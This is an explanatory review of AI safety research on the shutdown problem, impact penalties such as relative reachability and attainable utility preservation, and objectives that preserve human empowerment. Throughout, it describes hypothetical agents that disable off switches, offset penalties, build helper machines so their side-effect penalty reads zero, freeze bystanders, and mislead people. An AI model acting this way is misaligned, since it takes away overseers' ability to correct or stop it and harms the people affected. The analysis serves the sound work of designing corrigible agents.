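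*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that private information can lead a robot to avoid shutdown even if the person is rational and wants the same outcomes. For example, suppose a robot has tested a program and knows that running it is worth 10. The person has not seen the test and thinks the program is probably harmful, so they would refuse. The robot expects 10 from running the program without asking and 0 from asking. Showing the person the test results would solve the problem, but only if the person can understand and trust them.

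Another limit, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, is that their robot can learn about the person's preferences only from the person's use of the switch. In the example with +10 and −10, a robot that could learn the answer elsewhere would also average 6 and would no longer need to defer.

### Requests and preferences

Thornley proves that, under some innocuous-looking conditions, an agent with a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed will try to cause or prevent the press accordingly. Another theorem suggests that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. To avoid the problem, designers have to find a condition of the theorems that a useful agent could violate.

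One condition is that the agent cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it has interfered with the button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that this overlooks the effect of a request. A dog may want to eat something it has found on a walk but drop it when its owner says so. An agent may likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. The request is evidence that continuing could do harm, and an agent that respects people's wishes also has a reason not to disobey. The tests in *ShutdownMod* (2026) insert shutdown requests into recorded runs of AI agents and let the agent check that a request is valid before deciding whether to stop.

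This reply assumes that the agent already cares about what people want, but Thornley starts from the possibility that designers can't ensure this. Thorstad answers that an agent that doesn't do everything people want can still heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe. That is plausible if the agent's values are roughly right, but an agent with badly wrong values may use the request to predict what people will do without seeing any reason to stop.

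### Incomplete preferences

Another possibility is to drop the assumption, also part of Kreps's first condition, that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes. An agent with *incomplete preferences* has *preferential gaps*, which are pairs of options where it neither prefers one nor considers them equally good. Slightly improving one option distinguishes a gap from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will choose whichever one raises its salary by 100 dollars. Someone with a gap between a career in music and a career in law may still have no preference when one of them pays 100 dollars more.

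Thornley's work led to a proposal called *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST. A trajectory is everything the agent does and encounters until it shuts down. Under POST, an agent that collects coins can prefer three coins in five steps to two coins in five steps, but it has no preference between either of these and one coin in two steps. This lack of preference cannot be indifference, because an agent that considered the short run exactly as good as each of the long ones would also have to consider two coins in five steps as good as three.

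An agent with no preference about when it shuts down has no reason to give up coins to change the shutdown time. But POST covers only comparisons between trajectories of known length. Most real actions leave some chance of shutdown at many different times, so the agent also needs a rule for comparing gambles over trajectories of different lengths.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines incomplete preferences with the idea behind the off-switch game. It models shutdown as part of a game in which a machine assists a person whose preferences it does not fully know. Each act comes with an instruction to shut down or not, and preferences about the task and preferences about shutdown must not depend on each other.

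Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained reinforcement-learning agents to satisfy POST in small grid worlds. They measured *Neutrality* by the entropy of the run's length, which is highest when the agent makes every available length equally likely. They measured *Usefulness* by the coins the agent collected, as a share of the most it could have collected in a run of the same length. The trained agents scored near the maximum on both.

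Thorstad's main criticism is that this imposes a high *safety tax*, a loss of performance in exchange for safety. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in two steps, or press a button that delays shutdown by three steps and collect 99. An ordinary agent presses the button. A neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 50 coins, yet it gets a perfect score for Usefulness because it collects every coin it can in each run. The loss has no upper limit, since the longer run could offer any number of coins.

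Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who refuses to pay taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they will be better off with the money. This person ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. The neutral agent similarly ignores that pressing the button gives it time to collect more coins. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of Usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning of the word.

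The number of possible lengths limits the proportion of coins a neutral agent loses. With two lengths, it collects at least half as many coins as an ordinary agent, but with ten it might collect only a tenth as many. It also delays shutdown half the time when it loses no coins by doing so, which its overseers may not want. Its random choices are therefore better seen as evidence that it has no preference about length. A more direct test of safety is whether it would give up coins to delay shutdown.

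Whether the lost performance is justified depends on how likely ordinary agents are to resist shutdown and how much harm they could do. Thorstad thinks the argument that they would resist catastrophically is incomplete. Designers could reduce the loss by letting people decide how long the agent runs. If the overseers can see that three more steps would yield 98 more coins, they can press the delay button themselves, and the agent needs no preference about when it stops.

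## Objectives that limit an agent's control or widen people's options

An agent that accepts every correction can still do lasting harm before anyone notices a mistake. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because of an error in its reward function. Its designers can correct the function at once, but the equipment stays broken. An *impact measure* is meant to prevent this by penalizing an agent for how much its action changes what is still achievable. Other proposals go further and make people's options the agent's goal.

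### A penalty for closing off states

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's ordinary reward r at every step:

r − β × d(s; s′).

Here s is the state the agent has brought about, s′ is a *baseline* state for comparison, d measures how far s falls short of s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A penalty is more flexible than a ban on irreversible actions because it still lets a robot break eggs to make an omelette if the omelette is valuable enough.

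The simplest choice of d is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. But any irreversible act then incurs the maximum penalty, whether the robot breaks one vase or a hundred. *Relative reachability* looks at every state instead. Write R(x; z) for how easily the agent can get from state x to state z. If delay doesn't matter, this is the highest probability of ever getting there. The penalty is then

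d(s; s′) = average over all states z of max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0),

which counts lost access and ignores gains.

Suppose a robot must cross a room with ten floor positions and one vase. The vase may be intact or broken, so there are 20 states. The robot can reach all 20 while the vase is intact but only 10 once it is broken, so breaking it has a penalty of 0.5β. If the penalty applies once, and walking around the vase reduces the robot's reward by 2, the robot will walk around whenever β is above 4. If breaking eggs also halves the reachable states and an omelette gives a reward of 50, the robot will still make one as long as β is below 100.

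With several vases, breaking k of them gives d = 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. Breaking one gives 0.5 and breaking two gives 0.75, but the tenth adds only about 0.001, so a robot that has already broken nine has little reason to spare it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people care about. This would help, but it requires some of the human guidance that a general penalty was meant to avoid.

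Penalising lost empowerment would be a poor substitute for relative reachability. If a robot replaces a dish of sushi with a vase, it may be able to bring about as many distinguishable futures as before, in which case its empowerment has not fallen even though the sushi is gone. Relative reachability counts the states that contained the sushi as lost.

### A penalty for changing what the agent could achieve

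*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, uses goals in place of states. The designers supply some auxiliary reward functions, which need not include the correct one. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest total discounted reward the agent could get under the i-th function after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

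where R is its ordinary reward function and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose a robot could earn 10 under each of three auxiliary functions, and one of them rewards only states with an intact vase. Breaking the vase changes that 10 to 0, so the penalty is λ × 10/30.

The method assumes that different goals depend on the same things. For example, spilled paint hinders every goal that needs a clean floor. An agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will therefore often stay able to pursue the correct one, even if nobody has written it down.

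According to Turner and colleagues, AUP penalises gains as well as losses to deter the agent from avoiding shutdown. An agent that expects people to switch it off could achieve more under almost any auxiliary function by disabling the switch, and a penalty for losses alone would not discourage this. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also hold the agent back from changes people want.

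### What to compare an action with

One possible baseline is the agent's starting state, but this makes the agent responsible for everything that happens afterwards. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test worlds, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent with this baseline may take the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.

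Another possibility is the *inaction baseline*, the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The customer eats in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the robot gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. If the penalty counts changes in both directions, then in the 20-state room the rescue leaves a difference of 0.5 from the baseline, in which the vase is broken. With β = 10 and 15 steps left, the penalty for leaving the vase safe would total 75. The robot therefore scores higher if it collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break, which researchers call *offsetting*.

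The *stepwise inaction baseline* removes this incentive by comparing each action only with doing nothing at that moment. The robot receives one penalty for rescuing the vase and none for leaving it alone afterwards. Putting the vase back is a new action with its own penalty, provided the measure looks ahead to when the vase breaks. To look ahead, the agent simulates doing nothing from then on, once after taking the action and once after not taking it, and compares the results.

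Looking ahead also matters when an agent has an off switch. Suppose the only auxiliary function gives 1 per step while the agent is on, and people will switch the agent off unless it disables the switch within two steps. If the agent does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step, so disabling it now appears to gain only 1. Disabling it now gains 1/(1 − γ) compared with doing nothing at every step, or 250 at γ = 0.996.

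The stepwise baseline has faults too. For an agent driving along a winding road, doing nothing means a crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. The baseline also penalizes some desirable offsetting. A robot that opens a door to bring in a parcel should close it again, but closing it counts as another change because doing nothing would leave the door open.

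### How the penalties performed

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds, using 30 randomly generated auxiliary functions. In two of them, all the agents with a penalty avoided pushing a crate into a corner and bumping into a person, while an agent without a penalty did both. In the other three worlds, the results differed between penalty designs.

| Agent | Leaves the off switch working | Leaves a rescued vase safe | Does not interfere with a moving pallet |
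|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, stepwise baseline, looking ahead | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same without looking ahead | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same, penalising losses only | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline, losses only | No | No | Yes |
| No penalty | No | Yes | Yes |

AUP worked with as few as five random auxiliary functions, which supports the idea that different goals depend on the same things. The penalty weight λ had to be chosen carefully. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 but ended the episode, which reduced every auxiliary value to zero and so incurred a penalty of exactly λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task.

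Krakovna and colleagues later compared relative reachability and attainable utility, using each of the three baselines. Both measures performed well with the stepwise baseline in the sushi, vase and box worlds. For the off-switch world, they had results only for the other two baselines. With the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalised for gains as well left it alone.

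These are old results from very small environments. Exact relative reachability requires comparing all pairs of states, which is impractical in much larger ones. More recent work uses other methods to score what an action puts at risk. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the agent runs rather than fixing it in advance, which gives guarantees about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Presumably someone still has to recognise an undesirable outcome when it happens, which is easier for a deleted file than for a gradual loss of control.

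### Acting through a helper

Both measures score what the agent itself could still do, which leaves a loophole. Suppose the robot with three auxiliary values of 10 considers building a second machine. If the machine obeyed the robot, those values would rise and the robot would incur a penalty. But the robot could instead build a machine that pursues only the robot's main goal and helps or hinders the robot just enough to keep all three values at 10. The penalty would be zero, even if the second machine rearranged the whole building. Once the machine exists, it keeps working whether or not the robot does anything, so the stepwise baseline includes its later effects.

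Offsetting works for a similar reason. The agent restores the number that the penalty measures, which is easier than restoring the world or leaving it alone. Building such a helper would take great precision, and the robot would have to avoid large penalties while building it. A simple learning agent is therefore unlikely to discover the trick, but a very capable one would have an incentive to look for it.

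The people in the building could lose most of their options while the robot's score stayed the same. Heitzig and Potham (2026) make the general point in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that both penalties are defined from the agent's perspective and do not measure what people can do.

### Making people's options the goal

In 2017 Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed empowerment as a replacement for the three laws of robotics, and discussed a robot that would maintain one person's empowerment. Since empowerment is hard to compute, Du and colleagues (2020) used a substitute, the variance of the states a person would reach by acting at random. A robot can estimate this without knowing the person's goal, but variance measures spread more than choice. The variance is 25 for someone equally likely to end up at either end of a ten-metre corridor, but only 8.25 for someone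 equally likely to end up at any of ten doors spaced one metre apart. A moving floor that carried people around at random would also produce a high variance.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, start from goals instead. Their robot calculates people's power as follows:

1. It lists goals a person might have. A goal is a set of states, such as all those in which the person is outdoors. The robot does not guess which goal the person actually has.
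2. It predicts how the person would act for each goal. The prediction combines habits with imperfect choices, in which better actions are more likely. It assumes the person expects the worst from the robot, except where the robot has committed itself.
3. It calculates the probability V(g) that the person would reach each goal g, given how the robot will really behave.
4. It adds the squares of these probabilities, X = Σ V(g)². The person's power is log₂ X bits.
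5. It scores each moment by −(Σ 1/X)^η, where the sum runs over people and η is slightly above 1.
6. It adds up these scores over time, with a discount rate, and usually chooses actions that raise the total. It does not maximise strictly, because the metric may leave out something important.

Squaring the probabilities favours reliable options. A person who can reach either of two goals for certain has X = 2, or 1 bit. A person who can choose between two coin tosses, each deciding between a different pair of goals, can reach each of the four goals with probability 1/2. This gives X = 4 × (1/2)² = 1, or 0 bits.

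Heitzig and Potham tried the metric in a grid world where a locked door separated a person from their goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, opened the door and moved out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour, although the robot had little else to do in a world with one person and one door.

The formulas also lead the robot to limit the length of menus, because people make more mistakes when they have more alternatives. If a person picks the right one of two options 95% of the time, the best menu for them under Heitzig and Potham's model of choice has about 18 options, even though they would then pick the one they wanted only about half the time. They also lead the robot to label its buttons, since a person who doesn't know what a button does cannot use it to reach a goal.

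The robot sometimes asks for confirmation before obeying. For a patient person who errs 10% of the time, the 2025 paper calculates that the robot should ask twice. The 2026 paper also counts the time that a successful round of questions takes, which reduces the number to one.

### When the robot would accept being switched off

In Heitzig and Potham's model of shutdown, the robot can disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. Working buttons give the person extra options, but the person loses the robot's help whenever it is off.

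Suppose X is 100 with the robot's help, γ is 0.99, and at each opportunity the person has a 1% chance of pausing the robot and a 1% chance of destroying it. The robot then disables both buttons only if X would fall to about 1 without its help, and otherwise leaves only the pause button working. If the chance of destruction is instead 0.1%, the robot leaves both buttons working when X would be at least about 92 without its help.

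The robot may also disable its pause button in some cases. In a 2026 simulation where the person's power was 100 with the robot and 90 without it, the robot left the button working only if it estimated that the chance of the person pressing it was less than about one in eleven.

This is weaker than corrigibility, because whether the robot accepts the button depends on how useful it thinks it is. A robot that greatly overestimates its usefulness would disable the button, and people may urgently need to stop such a robot. The model does not include the possibility that the robot is doing harm, so its results describe a robot whose view of people's power is roughly right.

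### Adding up the power of many people

Heitzig and Potham derive a related objective in 2026 from explicit conditions. Each person's ability to reach a goal now counts for less the longer it takes. If I is a person's power in bits, the power of everyone together at one moment is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum runs over people and ξ sets how strongly the formula favours those with little power. With ξ = 1, two people with 3 bits and 1 bit have P = 0.68, while two people with 2 bits each have P = 1.

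This form follows from conditions the total must meet. For example, the total must not depend on which person has which amount of power, and it must rise when power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one. Adding a person with unlimited power must leave it unchanged, because the measure is mainly about preventing disempowerment.

A second formula covers the future:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηPₜ))^ρ],

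where Pₜ is the value of P after t steps and E is the average over possible futures. A higher η makes the robot less willing to trade power at one time for power at another, and a higher ρ makes it more averse to uncertainty.

The formula partly protects a person's last choice. If everyone has 1 bit, gains to 2^ξ − 1 or fewer other people, however large, cannot offset reducing one person to 0 bits. With ξ = 1, gains to one other person cannot offset that loss, but gains to two can. For example, three people with 1 bit each contribute 1.5 to the sum in P. Reducing one to 0 bits and raising the other two to 3 bits each lowers the sum to 1.25, so P rises. Protecting each person in a city of a million would require ξ to be about 20.

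The value of P also depends on who is counted. Every additional person with finite power adds a positive term to the sum and so lowers P. For example, adding a second person with 1 bit of power to a population of one such person lowers P from 1 to 0. This causes no problem if the list of people is fixed, because someone who dies stays on the list with very little power. If the list changed as people were born and died, the robot would have a reason to prefer a smaller population. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that population ethics and identifying who counts as human are likely to pose problems in very large settings. Designers would have to settle these problems before using the formula on a whole society.

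### Helping one person at another's expense

Leaving someone out of an assistant's objective can matter even in a small environment. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant that serves one user while a bystander moves around the same five-by-five grid. Boxes and walls block the way, and both people keep receiving new destinations. The assistant's objective does not include the bystander's empowerment.

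Yang and colleagues generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four levels of ability. In each layout they trained one assistant to raise the user's empowerment over three steps and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. They counted a bystander as disempowered if the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often this happened.

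| What the assistant can do | Raises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The 96% is the clearest result, and it suggests that an assistant's objective can matter more than its abilities. Yang and colleagues propose that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user, and froze the bystander to remove it. When the other assistant calculated the user's empowerment, it expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less reason to freeze them.

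The lower figures are harder to interpret. The paper counts any fall in a bystander's empowerment, so an assistant equally likely to help or harm bystanders would score about 50%. The paper also measures harm relative to a random assistant. In one layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner and the trained assistant left them there. Because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box by accident, the trained one counted as disempowering the bystander.

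Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to increase the sum of both people's empowerment. Of 106 layouts in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. An assistant that considers bystanders needs a rule for how much each person counts and a model of what each can do. Heitzig and Potham's formula provides such a rule, but a household robot would still have to know about a neighbour whose path it blocks.

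### Having influence and getting what one wants

Yang and colleagues measure empowerment, while Heitzig and Potham measure people's chances of reaching goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, which Heitzig wrote with Jaime Ruiz-Serra and Tomáš Gavenčiak in November 2026, connects the two through *goal revelation*. This is the number of bits an observer would learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. The paper proves that

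a minimum set by the person's power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information carried by the person's actions ≤ empowerment.

If people usually reach their goals, an observer can guess the goal from the outcome, so high power means that outcomes must carry some information about goals. Goals affect the world only through people's actions, so outcomes cannot carry more information about goals than those actions convey. Empowerment is the most information that any way of acting could convey.

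None of these steps works in reverse. Suppose a person has four possible goals and three turns to act. A robot can either give them a board of seven switches that affect nothing they care about or let them reach any one of the four goals. With the board, the person can flip one switch or none on each turn, which gives 8³ = 512 possible histories and 9 bits of empowerment. With the goals, they can choose which one to reach and when, or reach none, which gives 13 histories and 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would offer the board, although it leaves them unable to reach any goal.

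Goal revelation fails in another way. Suppose each of two buttons produces the result on its label 90% of the time and nothing useful otherwise. If someone swaps the wires, an observer can still work out which button the person meant to press, so revelation stays at 0.9 bits. But the person's chance of getting what they want falls from 90% to zero.

The measures also disagreed in randomly generated cases without such traps. Across 1,000 simulated environments, the state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation only 57.8% of the time. These results support measuring whether people can reach their goals, provided the list of goals is good. The paper does not claim that any of the measures is a safe objective by itself.

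It does suggest a way to monitor a system already in use. Suppose people have eight possible goals and reach the one they pursue 75% of the time, while a typical outcome satisfies two of the eight, so chance alone would give 25%. Goal revelation must be at least 0.79 bits out of a possible 3. A company could estimate goal revelation from its records if it knew which goal each person was pursuing. A fall over time could be a sign that users were losing influence.

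### Options people do not want

A long list of trivial goals can outweigh a short list of important ones. If a robot can give someone a choice of 64 kitchen paint colours or a choice of eight medical treatments, the colours count for 6 bits and the treatments for 3. Heitzig and Potham recognise that some goals come in many more variations than others. They consider treating every state as a goal instead, but the result then depends on how finely the robot's model divides up the world. They also suggest that the robot could learn which goals are likely and give them more weight. That would bring back some of the uncertainty about people's wishes that their approach tries to avoid.

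A robot that protects people's future options may also refuse to give them what they want now. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, the robot can give a person a pill that causes a permanent coma. With γ = 0.99 and X = 100 while the person is awake, the robot provides the pill only if the person's chance of taking it at each step is below about one in a million.

Few people would object to this refusal, but the same calculation applies to other irreversible choices. Someone who takes a monastic vow gives up many possible lives for one they think better, and the robot would count this as a loss of power. It would also resist tying Ulysses to the mast, unless it recognised that he would steer badly once he heard the Sirens. In the model where the robot asks for confirmation, it does eventually obey, but its objective there counts only the person's present power. If the objective also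 counted later power, the robot would have a reason to keep delaying a choice that would rule out many others.

### Control in order to protect control

A robot may gain a lot of control while increasing people's power. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a robot opens a series of boxes of switches. Suppose each box contains ten switches, and a person can read the labels on only four. The robot hands over those four and opens the next box without stopping to pass on the other six, which would be useless to the person. After five boxes, the person has 20 switches and the robot has 30. The robot has no reason to use its switches unless doing so opens another box, in which case it will use them.

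Heitzig and Potham think it debatable whether this is a problem, since the person gains power too. But the robot calculates people's power from its own expected behaviour. If it controls the only door and plans to open it whenever someone asks, it counts everyone as able to leave. If its plan changes or its prediction is wrong, people have less power than it calculated.

The objective can also favour deception. Suppose two people can each choose whether to cooperate. If only one cooperates, that person reaches their goal with probability 1/3 and the other is certain to reach theirs. If both cooperate, each succeeds with probability 3/4, and if neither does, each succeeds with probability 1/6. If they had accurate expectations, only one would cooperate, and the sum of 1/X would be 1 + 9 = 10. If the robot convinces each that the other will not cooperate, both will, and the sum falls to 3.6.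 The robot prefers the lower sum, so it prefers to mislead them. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for false beliefs about what others will do.

To discourage dependence on the robot, they suggest making it assume that it might break down or turn against people. Suppose a person has X = 50 on their own, X = 100 if they rely completely on the robot, and X = 1 if they rely on it and it permanently breaks down. If the robot minimises the discounted sum of 1/X at γ = 0.99 and assumes it will never fail, it encourages reliance. If it assumes a chance of breakdown above about 1 in 10,000 per step, it keeps the person independent. The designers would have to set this assumed chance themselves, because a robot that misjudges its own reliability would also set it wrongly.
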